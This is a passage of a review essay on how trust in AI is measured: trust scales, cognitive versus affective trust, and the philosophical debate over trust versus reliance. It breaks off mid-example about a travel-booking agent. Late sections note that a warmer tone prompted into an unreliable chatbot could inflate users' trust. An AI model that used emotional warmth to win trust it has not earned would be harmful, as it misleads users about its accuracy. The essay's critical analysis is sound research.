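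The model accounted for 81 per cent of the differences in trust, an unusually high figure. Part of the reason is probably that the questions about competence and trust were too similar. Someone who agrees that HOIA is "competent and effective" at spotting close contacts has almost agreed that its information can be trusted. Researchers often check for this problem with the Fornell-Larcker criterion, which requires a construct to be more closely related to its own statements than to any other construct. Trust in HOIA failed this check, because the figure for its own statements was 0.79 and its correlation with competence was 0.84. Sousa and Kalju nevertheless report that every construct passed.

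Asking about everything in one sitting adds to the problem. A respondent who is in a good mood, or who tends to agree with questionnaire statements, will rate both competence and trust higher. The voting study and the five-country study described below also measured the predictors and the outcome in one questionnaire. Researchers could reduce the effect by measuring trust some weeks after the beliefs, or by recording what people do with the system.

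The HOIA survey shows why the second remedy would be worthwhile. Of the 78 respondents, 61 had downloaded the app, but 20 of them had never opened it, so a count of downloads would have overstated how many people relied on it. The sample was also far from typical, since about half of the respondents had opened an app that hardly anyone in the country used. Sousa and Kalju conclude that trust affected people's predisposition to use HOIA, but their model ends at trust, with no arrow from trust to use.

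### A robot that works beside people

In *A trust scale for human-robot interaction*, Pinto, Sousa and colleagues (2022) translated the scale into Portuguese and adapted it to collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. They tested eleven statements on 239 participants, and a model with a single general factor, which they called trust, fitted the answers well.

In the voting and tracing-app models, believing that a system is competent makes people trust it. The robot model reverses the direction of the arrows. It treats trust as what the specific beliefs have in common, so a high rating for competence is a sign of trust, not a cause of it. Both kinds of model can fit the same answers. The difference matters to designers because, if perceived competence is only a symptom of a generally favourable attitude, publishing better test results might change little.

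Pinto and colleagues also found that men's and women's trust scores differed (p = 0.04). One group may trust the robot more, or the two groups may understand the statements differently. Average scores alone cannot show which, and comparisons between countries have the same problem.

### The four beliefs and nine statements

The present scale has a fourth belief, structural assurance. The researchers had removed it from the model after early tests but brought it back because they thought the scale had a gap for AI. Beltrão and colleagues explain that the law on AI was unsettled, so they decided to ask how protected people feel rather than measure how protected they are. A user can therefore have high structural assurance in a country with no relevant law.

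Competence is the belief that the system has the functions its task requires and performs the task effectively. The scale defines benevolence as the belief that the system acts in the user's interest even when nothing obliges or rewards it to. In practice, this definition means that the system gives users enough support to reach their goals. Benevolence in this sense is close to what Lankton and McKnight call helpfulness, which doesn't require the system to care about anyone's interests.

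Perceived risk is the user's estimate of what could go wrong. The definition comes from research on online marketplaces, where buyers feared fraud and broken promises, but the scale's statements cover negative consequences of any kind. Mayer and colleagues keep risk separate from trust, but in the HCTM it is one of the influences on trust, and it counts toward the scale's total score. So two systems that people consider equally competent and well-meaning will get different scores if one sorts holiday photographs and the other doses insulin.

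*How Much Trust is Enough?* sets out the current nine statements, with blanks for the name of the system and its task. People answer each on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Suppose a radiologist is rating a tool that picks out urgent X-rays so that she can read them first. Her answers might look like this, with the statements lightly reworded to fit the tool:

| Construct | Statement | Answer | Counted as |
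|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The tool is competent and effective in finding urgent X-rays | 4 | 4 |
| Competence | It performs this role very well | 4 | 4 |
| Perceived risk | There could be negative consequences when using it | 4 | 2 |
| Perceived risk | It is risky to interact with it | 3 | 3 |
| Benevolence | It will act in my best interest | 3 | 3 |
| Benevolence | It will do its best to help me if I need help | 4 | 4 |
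| Benevolence | It is interested in understanding my needs and preferences | 2 | 2 |
| Structural assurance | Government-provided legal and technological structures protect me when I use it | 2 | 2 |
| Structural assurance | I can trust it because the regulations on such tools are robust and safe | 2 | 2 |

Agreeing that something is risky suggests less trust, so the scoring rule subtracts each answer about risk from 6. Her 4 becomes a 2, and her 3 stays a 3. The nine numbers then add up to 26, and the trust score is their mean, 2.89.

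That is close to the middle of the scale and within the range that *How Much Trust is Enough?* tentatively labels adequate. The means for each construct are more informative: 4.0 for competence, 3.0 for benevolence, 2.5 for risk (reverse-scored), and 2.0 for structural assurance. The radiologist thinks the tool works well but doubts that anything protects her if it goes wrong. A colleague who gave 2s for competence, 4s for structural assurance, and the same answers otherwise would also score 2.89. Clearer liability rules might reassure the radiologist but would not help the colleague, who doubts that the tool works.

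The mean also gives the beliefs unequal weight for no theoretical reason. Benevolence has three statements and the others have two each, so benevolence contributes a third of the score.

Several of the statements suit professional users badly. Most of the danger from a missed tumour falls on the patient, but the statements are about whether the tool acts in "my" interest and whether the law protects "me". One radiologist might answer with her patients in mind and another with her insurance. Any well-informed user of a medical tool ought to agree with the first statement about risk, that negative consequences are possible, but agreement lowers the trust score. Training staff about the tool's real limits could therefore make their trust look weaker even if they remained just as willing to use it.

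The last statement in the table also needs rewriting. Because it begins "I can trust", respondents have to judge both the tool and a reason for trusting it in a single answer. A radiologist who trusts the tool because she has checked its results, but who thinks the regulations are poor, has no good answer.

The score measures perceived trustworthiness, although researchers call it a trust score. None of the nine statements covers what the respondent is willing to do. To test the model, Beltrão and colleagues added three statements about trust itself, including one about being willing to use the system, but these do not count towards the score. The radiologist's 2.89 sums up her opinions of the tool and its legal setting, but does not show whether she would let it decide which patient waits.

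*Factors Influencing Trust Assessment in Technology* used the earlier 12-statement version of the scale in a study of WhatsApp with 91 users and five designers. It concludes that the scale is useful and easy to use, but that people using it in design work need more guidance on how to analyse and interpret the answers.

### The same questions in five countries

In 2023 and 2024, Beltrão and colleagues surveyed 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia about police use of facial recognition. Participants watched a two-minute video about systems in China and London and imagined a similar system in their own country. The researchers chose a technology that was not yet widespread so that differences in past experience would not distort the comparison.

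The researchers began with 11 statements and removed two that worked badly in some countries. One was about the need for caution when using the system. In Mongolia, answers to it were almost unrelated to the other answers about risk, which may be because people think caution is sensible with any police technology, whether or not it is dangerous. Removing the two statements improved the results, but the researchers used the same answers to choose the remaining nine and to test them, which tends to make a questionnaire look better than it will with new people.

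The main question was whether the scale measures the same thing in each country, which is called measurement invariance. A benevolence score is a weighted combination of three answers, and the weights may vary between countries. If the answer about the user's best interest counted most in Estonia and the answer about getting help counted most in Malaysia, the same score would mean different things in the two countries.

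To test this, the researchers compared the countries in pairs. For each construct, they calculated scores with one country's weights and again with the other's, and measured how closely the two sets of scores agreed. They then shuffled the participants between the two countries at random, 1,000 times, to see how much disagreement chance would produce. If the real disagreement was larger than in 95 per cent of the shuffles, they judged the construct not comparable.

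Only three of the ten country pairs passed on every construct: Singapore with Brazil, Singapore with Estonia, and Mongolia with Malaysia. Competence passed in all ten pairs, but trust failed in five. Three of the seven pairs that failed did so only on trust, and narrowly, so the scale may work across countries a little better than the number of passing pairs suggests. However, each country had fewer than 135 participants, and with so few people the test can easily miss a real difference. Even in the three pairs that passed, average scores differed on at least one construct, and the researchers warn against pooling the data.

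The path coefficients also varied, as did R².

| | Brazil | Malaysia | Mongolia | Singapore | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Competence | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Perceived risk | −0.24 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Structural assurance | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| R² | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Participants aged 18 to 24 | 70% | 71% | 44% | 2% | 12% |

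Benevolence had a larger coefficient than competence in Brazil, Malaysia and Mongolia, and a smaller one in Singapore and Estonia. (One passage in the article mistakenly reverses this.) Beltrão and colleagues suggest, with many caveats, that national culture may be the reason. They add that designers might emphasize support for users in the first three countries and technical quality in the other two.

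The last row of the table, calculated from the study's description of its samples, gives reason to doubt that the differences between countries are cultural. The researchers recruited whoever they could reach through local institutions and their own networks, and the samples differed greatly in age. The three countries where benevolence counted for more are also the three with many young participants. Brazil and Singapore are the only comparable pair with one country from each group, and their coefficients for competence differ significantly. But 70 per cent of the Brazilian participants were between 18 and 24, against 2 per cent of the Singaporeans, so the contrast could be between students and middle-aged adults as easily as between two cultures. The researchers acknowledge that age and gender differences may have influenced the results.

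Structural assurance had the largest or second-largest coefficient in every country, which supports the decision to bring it back. However, the wording of its second statement probably raised those coefficients. In this survey, the statement was that people can trust facial recognition because AI systems "are robust and safe". It doesn't mention laws or contracts, and it nearly repeats one of the statements used to measure trust, so some of the apparent effect of feeling protected may come from measuring trust twice. The newer wording is at least about regulations, which are part of structural assurance.

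Facial recognition was also an awkward choice for a scale about users, because the police use it and members of the public mostly just walk past the camera. It is hard to know what passers-by mean when they agree that such a system is interested in their "needs and preferences", and in four of the five countries this was the weakest of the three statements about benevolence. The statement about being willing to use the system is also unclear, because respondents might read it as asking whether they consent to police surveillance.

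### Propensity, or an opinion of one system

The statements in the HCTS refer to a particular system and task, so the answers are opinions about that system rather than signs of a general tendency to trust. Beltrão and colleagues nevertheless describe the HCTS as a measure of people's propensity to trust technology, and *How Much Trust is Enough?* does the same.

The choice of word is easier to understand when the system is hypothetical. People who have only seen a two-minute video know little about the system, so their answers will depend heavily on their general attitude to technology, or to the police. Researchers cannot tell from a single HCTS score how much of it comes from that attitude and how much from the video. To separate the two, they would have to measure general propensity separately before showing the video, or ask the same people about several different systems. Someone who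 gives low marks to a voting service, a voice assistant and a factory robot probably has a low propensity to trust, whereas someone who gives low marks only to the robot objects to the robot itself.

The difference affects what a design team does with a low score. If the hospital's managers read the radiologist's 2.0 for structural assurance as a sign of a suspicious personality, they may leave the tool as it is. If they read it as her opinion of the tool and its legal setting, they can ask her what protection she thinks is missing and check whether she is right.

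## Trust as judgement and trust as feeling

All four beliefs in the HCTM are judgements, which a person can make without feeling anything about the system. Other models divide trust into cognitive trust, a judgement that the system is competent and dependable, and affective trust, an emotional response to it. If these models are right, a friendlier voice could make people trust a system more even though it works no better.

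The distinction between trust as judgement and trust as feeling comes from research on colleagues. In 1995 Daniel McAllister distinguished trust based on a colleague's reliability and competence from trust based on emotional bonds and mutual care. *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature* (Legood, van der Werff and colleagues, 2022) calls this by far the most prominent way of dividing trust into kinds.

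### The Madsen-Gregor scale

In 2000 Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor applied a similar division to intelligent decision aids, programs that people consult before making a choice. They defined trust as how confident a user is in such a program's advice and how willing they are to act on it. They asked experienced computer users what they associated with trust in computers, then compared the suggestions with earlier theories, checked whether judges agreed on how to sort them, and analysed which answers tended to go together.

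The resulting questionnaire has 25 statements, which people rate on a 12-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* reproduces them all. In shortened form, they are:

| Side | Construct | The five statements |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Perceived reliability | The system always gives the advice I need; performs reliably; responds the same way in the same conditions; functions properly; analyses problems consistently |
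| Judgement | Perceived technical competence | It uses suitable methods; has sound knowledge of the problem; advises as well as a highly competent person; uses my information correctly; uses all the information it has |
| Judgement | Perceived understandability | I know how it will behave next time; understand how it will help me; know how to use it, if not exactly how it works; can follow what it does; know how to get the advice I need |
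| Feeling | Faith | I believe its advice without being certain; believe it over myself when unsure; expect the best solution from it when unsure; am confident in its unusual advice; feel certain it will solve hard problems, even without a reason to expect so |
| Feeling | Personal attachment | I would feel a loss without it; feel attached to using it; find that it suits my style of decision making; like using it; prefer making decisions with it |

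*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a guide to evaluating AI systems that explain their output, reports that the factor analysis accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in answers. It also gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Alpha is a measure of how consistently people answer a set of statements, with 1 as the maximum. For *k* statements on a common scale, it depends on *r*, the average correlation between two statements:

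alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With 25 statements, an average correlation of only 0.39 between them gives an alpha of 0.94. This alpha shows that the total score is fairly consistent, but it is not evidence that the statements all measure one thing. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short summary of the scale, notes that its developers had tested it but not reported a full validation.

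According to the same summary, the emotional components were the strongest indicators of trust. But the faith statements, though classed as emotional, contain little emotion. They describe believing advice without being certain of it, which is close to what Madsen and Gregor mean by trust, so we would expect them to be good indicators of it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* similarly questions the label "faith" because the statements seem to be about reliance and uncertainty. When Chancey and colleagues adapted the scale in 2017, they treated faith as a belief about the system's purpose, in Lee and See's sense, and had no separate construct for attachment.

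Trust scores from their version accounted for part of the effect of false alarms on how people responded to later alarms, but they did not account for whether people left the equipment alone while the alarm was silent.

High faith can also mean that someone trusts a system more than the evidence justifies, because they feel certain it will solve a problem without any reason to expect it. Yet agreeing that they feel this way raises their trust score. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, report that researchers often average all 25 answers into one figure. A careful user who trusts a system for good reasons will then score lower than an equally satisfied user who trusts it blindly.

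### A confidant and an engineer

A person can trust a program without feeling any warmth towards it. Suppose an engineer uses a program every day to calculate the loads on bridges, and has checked it against her own calculations for years. She would rate it highly for reliability and competence, and she is willing to rely on its results to build a bridge, but she has no affection for it.

She might still score fairly high on personal attachment. The program suits her style of decision making, she prefers deciding with it, and losing it would set her back weeks. She could agree with most of the attachment statements for entirely practical reasons. This may be why Razin and Feigh classify the Madsen-Gregor scale as a measure of performance-based trust despite its emotional side.

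Suppose a man knows that a chatbot often gets facts wrong but tells it about his divorce every night. Trust is specific to a task, so this isn't necessarily emotional trust without cognitive trust. He may judge the chatbot to be bad at facts but good at keeping secrets, and confide in it for that reason. A better test of whether feeling alone explains his trust would be a case where he learns that the company's staff read the conversations, minds this very much, and carries on because talking comforts him.

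A user who is attached to a chatbot may keep telling it his secrets because doing so comforts him, even though he no longer expects it to protect them. On Mayer and colleagues' definition, he does not trust the chatbot with his secrets, because he is knowingly accepting the risk that they will get out. A researcher who counts attachment as trust would say that he does trust it, and would predict his behaviour better. But that researcher could not distinguish him from a user who thinks his secrets are safe, and a company would need to respond to the two users differently.

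*Metrics for Explainable AI* suggests that "liking" would be a better name for attachment. It also describes a scale that Stephanie Merritt tested in 2011 on people screening luggage with a fictitious weapon detector. Factor analysis of the responses separated liking from trust. Someone can be fond of an old car, for example, without trusting it to cross a desert. Attachment may lead someone to trust a system, or may grow out of months of trusting it, but measuring it separately is safer than adding it to the trust score.

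Research on trust between colleagues has run into the same difficulty. Legood and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of teams in which cognitive and affective trust correlated at 0.76. Two qualities this closely related can still be distinct, but they should then have different causes or effects. Studies disagree about whether they do. Some link job performance more strongly to cognitive trust, some to affective trust, and some find no difference.

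Legood and colleagues also argue that the usual measures of affective trust contain little emotion. Someone's belief that a colleague cares about them is still a belief, even if it is about the relationship rather than the colleague's skills. They recommend treating trust as a single willingness to be vulnerable, which moods and emotions can influence along with many kinds of belief.

### Empathetic, cordial and patient

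A newer scale for AI agents keeps the distinction between cognitive and emotional trust. Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, used a semantic differential, a questionnaire in which respondents choose a point between two opposite adjectives, such as "incompetent" and "competent" or "apathetic" and "empathetic". The researchers took adjectives from five earlier models, including Madsen and Gregor's, and arranged them in 33 pairs.

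They then recruited 200 people in the United States through an online marketplace and kept the answers of 151. Each person read two short scenarios about a human or AI agent, such as a study tutor or a self-driving taxi, and rated the agent on every pair. The scenarios made the agent seem more or less trustworthy by describing either its competence or its warmth.

The answers formed two groups, which Shang and colleagues identified as cognitive and affective trust. They removed six pairs that did not clearly belong to one group, leaving 18 cognitive pairs and nine affective ones. The groups correlated at 0.78, almost the same as for human teams. Within each group, the answers were so similar (alphas of 0.98 and 0.96) that some pairs are probably redundant. Razin and Feigh give 0.95 as an upper limit for that reason.

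The six discarded pairs include "malicious–benevolent", "insincere–sincere" and "harmful–well-intentioned". Removing pairs that relate to both groups is normal, but it makes cognitive and affective trust look more separate than they were in respondents' minds. It also removed most of the pairs about goodwill. The remaining affective pairs are mainly about whether the agent's manner is empathetic, caring, cordial or patient.

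These adjectives describe the agent, whereas Madsen and Gregor's attachment statements describe the user. Someone can find a chatbot empathetic and feel nothing for it, or find its empathy irritating. Two studies of "affective trust", one using each scale, may therefore measure largely different things.

Shang and colleagues followed the survey with two experiments. In the first, 44 people read two chatbots' replies to a user who felt lonely. The researchers had prompted ChatGPT to write one set of replies that would inspire affective trust and one that lacked it. The warmer replies raised affective ratings by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, and cognitive ratings by 0.80. The pleasant tone may have misled readers about the chatbot's competence, or they may have judged it fairly, since a kind answer to a lonely person is also a better answer. This experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

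The second experiment is more useful because one of its two conversations was about a Wi-Fi problem, which warmth cannot fix. The other was about a personal conflict. Each of the 168 participants read one of four versions, with replies that were high or low in warmth and high or low in apparent competence. Warmth raised overall trust by roughly 1.7 points on a seven-point scale when the replies seemed incompetent, but made little difference when they seemed competent.

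If this result holds up, warmth adds most to trust when people have the least reason to trust. The experiment needs to be repeated, because the pattern appeared when the researchers compared the four versions but not when they used participants' own ratings of warmth and competence. Participants also read finished conversations and had nothing at stake, so the experiment measured what they said about trusting a chatbot rather than what they would do with its advice.

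The same experiment included an existing scale of moral trust, with adjectives such as "ethical" and "principled". These formed a third group and did not help to predict overall trust. This result is a weak reason to leave morality out of a model, since neither conversation raised a moral question. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the scenarios to bring out cognitive and affective trust.

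### Warmth and competence in China

The broadest evidence on warmth comes from *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of 2,187 adults in China. Its sample, aged 18 to 60, resembled the population in region, age and sex, which is rare in surveys about AI. The researchers measured 19 factors that might affect trust: six about the person, eight about AI, and five about the setting.

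The factors about AI mattered most, and among them warmth and competence had the strongest links to trust. The others were accountability, fairness, privacy protection, transparency, robustness and resemblance to humans. Warmth and competence also accounted for part of the links between other factors and trust. This may be because someone who thinks AI protects privacy also thinks it means well, and so trusts it more.

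The survey's term "warmth" comes from a theory of how people judge social groups, where it means how good or bad other people's intentions seem. This is closer to Mayer and colleagues' benevolence than to affection or a friendly tone, so the survey does not show that trust is partly an emotion. The result supports including beliefs about intentions in a model of trust in AI, but it gives designers no reason to make a product sound more caring.

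The trust questions were also unusually general, covering AI as a whole with statements such as "I am willing to allow AI to make all decisions". With no particular product to judge, people probably relied on a broad impression of AI, which would naturally include its goodwill and ability. The average answer was 3.15 out of 5, close to the middle.

Trust was related to people's willingness to share private data with AI and to support its use in hiring and firing. The researchers measured these intentions in the same survey as trust. Respondents rated AI's protection of privacy at only 2.12 out of 5 on average, so future research could usefully measure how many of them share private data with it anyway.

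### New scales for language models

Recent questionnaire studies have not settled how many parts trust has. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* finds a single factor, with an alpha of 0.90, in the PT-LLM-8, a short scale for large language models. The paper recommends using the overall score and looking at individual answers for more detail. The survey of generative AI users by Sun and colleagues, by contrast, separated competence from a combined factor of benevolence and integrity. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, found two factors in an older questionnaire about automation, but these were trust and distrust.

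The number of factors researchers find depends heavily on the questions they ask. If a scale has only one question on each of several qualities, they can hardly find a separate factor for each. Two factors are easy to find when a scale has nine pairs of adjectives about warmth and 18 about competence and related qualities, particularly if the researchers have written scenarios that vary warmth and competence. A single factor in the PT-LLM-8 is therefore compatible with two in Shang and colleagues' scale.

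A design team that wants to know whether users find a chatbot more accurate or merely more polite still needs separate scores for the two.

### Measuring feelings and producing them

Researchers who want trust models to include emotional trust argue that it affects whether people use a system at all. Shang and colleagues cite studies in which emotional trust was decisive in whether people accepted AI in preventive health care and financial advice. They add that patients with anxiety or depression may struggle to assess what a mental health chatbot can do, and may respond mostly to its tone. Research on human relationships also suggests that emotional trust survives mistakes better than cognitive trust does.

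That durability is also the main reason for caution, because trust that could keep a patient in treatment after one clumsy reply could also keep her following a chatbot that repeatedly gives dangerous advice. Shang and colleagues acknowledge the risk, citing work on overtrust in machines with social skills and on deception through emotional communication. They recommend using emotional means to build trust only when a system is already reliable and accurate.

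The condition is sensible, but a company could easily ignore it. In their own experiments, they made ChatGPT's replies warmer with only a prompt, and the maker of an unreliable chatbot could use the same one. The second experiment suggests that an unreliable chatbot might gain more from it than a reliable one would, at least if users had noticed its faults.

Feelings still belong in a trust model. A team that never measures them cannot tell whether a system's new voice has raised trust while accuracy stayed the same. To check, a team could give two groups of users the same answers, one in a friendlier tone, and ask how often they think the system is right. If the group that got the friendlier answers gives a higher figure, the tone has misled them.

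## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Every model described so far assumes that people can trust a computer. Some philosophers and computer scientists disagree, arguing that people trust one another but only rely on machines. In that case, asking whether an app cares about its user's interests makes no more sense than asking whether a ladder does. If they are right, the benevolence questions in the HCTM are about something that does not exist.

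In this debate, philosophers use "reliance" for both a behaviour and an attitude. The attitude, called "mere reliance" here, is counting on something to work without supposing that it has any goodwill or duty towards you.

### The objection

Its defenders differ on details, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To trust someone is to leave yourself open to harm from them, in the belief that their goodwill or sense of duty will stop them from doing it.
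2. Only a being with feelings or moral responsibility can have goodwill or duties, or betray anyone.
3. Computers have neither feelings nor moral responsibility.
4. So people cannot properly trust computers. They can trust the people who make and run them, and merely rely on the computers.

In *Trust Online*, Friedman, Kahn and Howe (2000) conclude that "people trust people, not technology." They take their idea of trust from the philosopher Annette Baier, who called it "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". They add that goodwill depends on consciousness and agency, which humans have and no technology yet has.

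Friedman and colleagues consider two objections to the view that machines can be relied on but not trusted. The first is that people often talk of trusting their brakes. The researchers think this loose usage does harm. If a remote server fails and someone loses data, the fault is technical, and calling it a violation of trust may lead people to look for ill will when the user needs an engineer. The second objection is that something as complex as the internet creates an atmosphere of trust, and so takes part in trust relationships itself. The researchers agree that surroundings matter, but only because people look to them for clues about how vulnerable they are and how well others mean.

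Shneiderman (2000), in *Designing Trust into Online Experiences*, reaches the same conclusion without mentioning consciousness. He defines trust as a positive expectation of a person or organisation, based on past performance and truthful guarantees. A customer whose network breaks can seek compensation from the company that supplied it, but not from the network itself. Better technology would not easily overcome this version of the objection, because even a conscious computer could not compensate a customer if it had no money and no legal standing.

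*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the fullest version of the argument that AI can be relied on but not trusted. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted AI technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. He compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that someone will do what you expect, whatever their motive. The affective account adds that they will do it out of goodwill towards you. The normative account adds that they will do it because they ought to, and that they deserve blame if they don't. AI satisfies only the rational account, which Ryan says describes reliance, not trust.

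Ryan's main support is an example from the philosopher Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he fears legal penalties. If the women know this, they can rely on him without trusting him, and if he behaves badly he will disappoint them but not betray them. Ryan thinks people relate to a lift or a computer in the same way. He also discusses a case from Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light although Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to call this a betrayal, because the robot's software left it no choice.

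The example of the employer shows that there are two attitudes, but it is less clear that only one of them should be called trust. Mayer and colleagues' model can already describe the position of the women, who expect decent treatment but would rate the employer low on benevolence and integrity. Most of the models define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which does not require a belief in anyone's goodwill, so the dispute is partly about what the word means.

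The question is also about blame, and that part matters more. If a car's automated driving causes a crash, Ryan argues, the manufacturer must not be able to avoid blame by pointing to the car's autonomy, and calling the car trustworthy makes this easier. Friedman and colleagues fear the opposite error, of treating a technical failure as a moral one. Both dangers are real, but an investigator can avoid them by asking what failed and who was responsible for it, whether the passengers say they trusted the car or only relied on it.

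Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. This limit suited the systems of 2020 better than it suits today's chatbots and agents, which handle many kinds of tasks. But his reasons concern feeling and responsibility, and a system does not gain either just by handling more tasks.

### Do people treat computers as people?

The usual reply is that people respond to computers socially, whatever philosophers conclude. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people's dealings with computers, television and new media are "fundamentally social and natural", an idea they called the media equation. They started from ordinary politeness. You will probably be kinder about a book if its author phones to ask what you thought of it than if a stranger asks.

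*Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports a study in which 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then assessed its performance. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical one, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it better and more uniform ratings, as if to spare its feelings. A second study, of 30 people using voice-based computers, had the same result. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) attributes such findings to people applying social rules to computers "mindlessly", out of habit and without believing that the machine is a person. This account is known as "computers are social actors".

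Each study split 30 people across three conditions, leaving only about ten in each group, and later evidence is mixed. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had people hold a text conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, and found that people behaved differently if they thought they were talking to a person. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) looked for the politeness effect with robots and found no support for it. Heyselaar (2023) revisited the early experiments and concluded, in the words of the paper's title, that *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. Chatbots may be different. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-repeat of a 2019 experiment, found that a conversational human style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, though the effects were generally smaller than before.

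A study of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, bears more directly on trust. In *Sorry, I Don't Understand …*, Zhang and Lee (2024) gave 163 American students 15 requests to put to Siri. Half, chosen at random, made functional requests, such as asking about the weather or for the answer to a sum, and the other half made social ones, such as asking whether Siri sleeps. The students then filled in the Madsen-Gregor scale. Reeves and Nass had claimed that people prefer machines with friendly, dominant and clearly recognisable personalities, so Zhang and Lee expected these qualities to raise trust.

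Neither friendliness nor dominance predicted overall trust for social or functional requests. Friendlier answers were associated with higher perceived reliability after social requests (coefficient 0.28) but lower perceived reliability after functional ones (−0.46).

Overall trust was higher after functional requests (80 points out of a possible 125) than after social ones (73), even though Siri made 109 mistakes in 1,196 functional answers and only 8 in 1,214 social ones. Perhaps a social answer, such as a joke about flying pigs, gives listeners little reason to think Siri is competent, even when it contains no mistakes.

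The finding about friendliness is less certain than the finding about requests. Zhang and Lee assigned the requests at random, but they rated the friendliness of Siri's answers themselves afterwards. In functional answers, friendliness and dominance were strongly negatively correlated (−0.73), which makes their effects hard to separate. Including both ratings also did not significantly improve the prediction of reliability for these answers. Zhang and Lee tested five parts of trust for each kind of request, so one or two significant results could be due to chance.

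Even if the result holds, it contradicts a particular claim about personality more than the general idea that people respond socially to computers. People may also want different personalities in human workers, such as a charming waiter and a brisk pharmacist.

### A real attitude can still be a mistake

Another reply is that people's questionnaire answers about machines form coherent constructs, as they did in Lankton and McKnight's survey of Facebook users. If people had no real attitude of trust towards machines, one might expect their answers to be noise. The HCTM's developers used both the social reply and this statistical one to defend studying trust between a user and a piece of technology.

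Neither reply addresses the objection as its defenders intend it. A survey might find that gamblers' beliefs about lucky numbers form several distinct factors, but that wouldn't show that any number is lucky. Evidence about how people respond to machines shows that they have an attitude, which Ryan does not deny. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had suggested that machines can be objects of "quasi-trust" because they appear to people as social others. Ryan answers that quasi-trust is misplaced trust, which may deceive people about what AI can do.

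The politeness experiments are also limited as a defence of trust, because people can be polite to a computer without being willing to depend on it. If the politeness is mindless, it is weak evidence of what they believe.

But the objection is a serious problem only for beliefs about a machine's goodwill, and it hardly affects beliefs about its competence. A driver may be willing to let a lane-keeping system steer because it has kept to its lane on similar roads, and if the evidence is good, her attitude is justified. She is mistaken only if she also believes that the system cares whether she gets home.

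### Trust that a contract will hold

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, accept that AI has no real intentions but still want to speak of trusting it. They replace goodwill with a contract, an idea they take from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant. A contract here is any stated or implied expectation about what the system will do, such as "it will not discriminate by race". Their definitions can be put as follows:

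- An AI system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person trusts the system with respect to that contract if the person believes it trustworthy in this sense and accepts being vulnerable to its actions.
- If the person sees no risk, there is no trust.

The contract has to be explicit, because a system can deserve trust under one contract and not under another. Suppose a credit-scoring program judges 90 per cent of salaried applicants correctly and 10 per cent of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. Overall it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who doesn't know that its accuracy differs between the groups has no reason to trust any of its decisions, but one who does know can trust it with salaried applicants.

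A belief that a system will keep a contract can be wrong. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that the belief may have nothing to do with how trustworthy the system is. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that a change in the system's ability to keep the contract could change the person's trust. They call all other trust unwarranted.

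Their example is a program with an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts the program because of its interface will often be right. But if engineers secretly made its predictions worse without changing the interface, the user would trust it just as much. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the program always works as the user expects.

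This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues admit that methods for this are underdeveloped, and the experiment also depends on what people see. Someone who asks a system five questions, for example, will hardly notice if its accuracy drops from 90 to 80 per cent.

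Warranted trust can also be too high. Suppose a user expects 95 correct answers in a hundred when the system gives 80, and expects 85 after the system drops to 70. The user's trust falls by the same amount as the system's performance, but it is 15 points too high both times.

*Trust in AI* (2022) turns the idea into a number. Given a system and a contract, the trustworthiness score is an estimate of how likely the system is to keep that contract, based on evidence about its behaviour:

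score = probability (the system keeps the contract, given the evidence)

Scores for several contracts and the possible consequences of failure then help people decide how closely to supervise the system. The score is subjective, so two careful people with different evidence can reach different figures, but neither has to judge whether the system has good intentions.

Jacovi and colleagues awkwardly reserve "trust" for automation that the user credits with intentions, and call the attitude to other automation "reliance". If two analysts had the same evidence about a fraud detector and acted the same way, the one who thinks of it as a clever colleague would trust it, while the one who thinks of it as a spreadsheet would rely on it. It is simpler to drop the condition about intentions and keep the contract.

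### An agent trained by a firm with its own interests

Suppose a consultant books her trips through an AI agent trained by a travel company that earns commission from some hotels. She trusts the agent under two contracts. The first is that it will book a room in the right city, on the right dates and within her budget. The second is that it will choose the hotel that suits her best, regardless of what that hotel pays the company.

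Her trust in the agent to keep the contract about dates and budget is warranted, because if it starts booking the wrong week, she will notice and trust it less.

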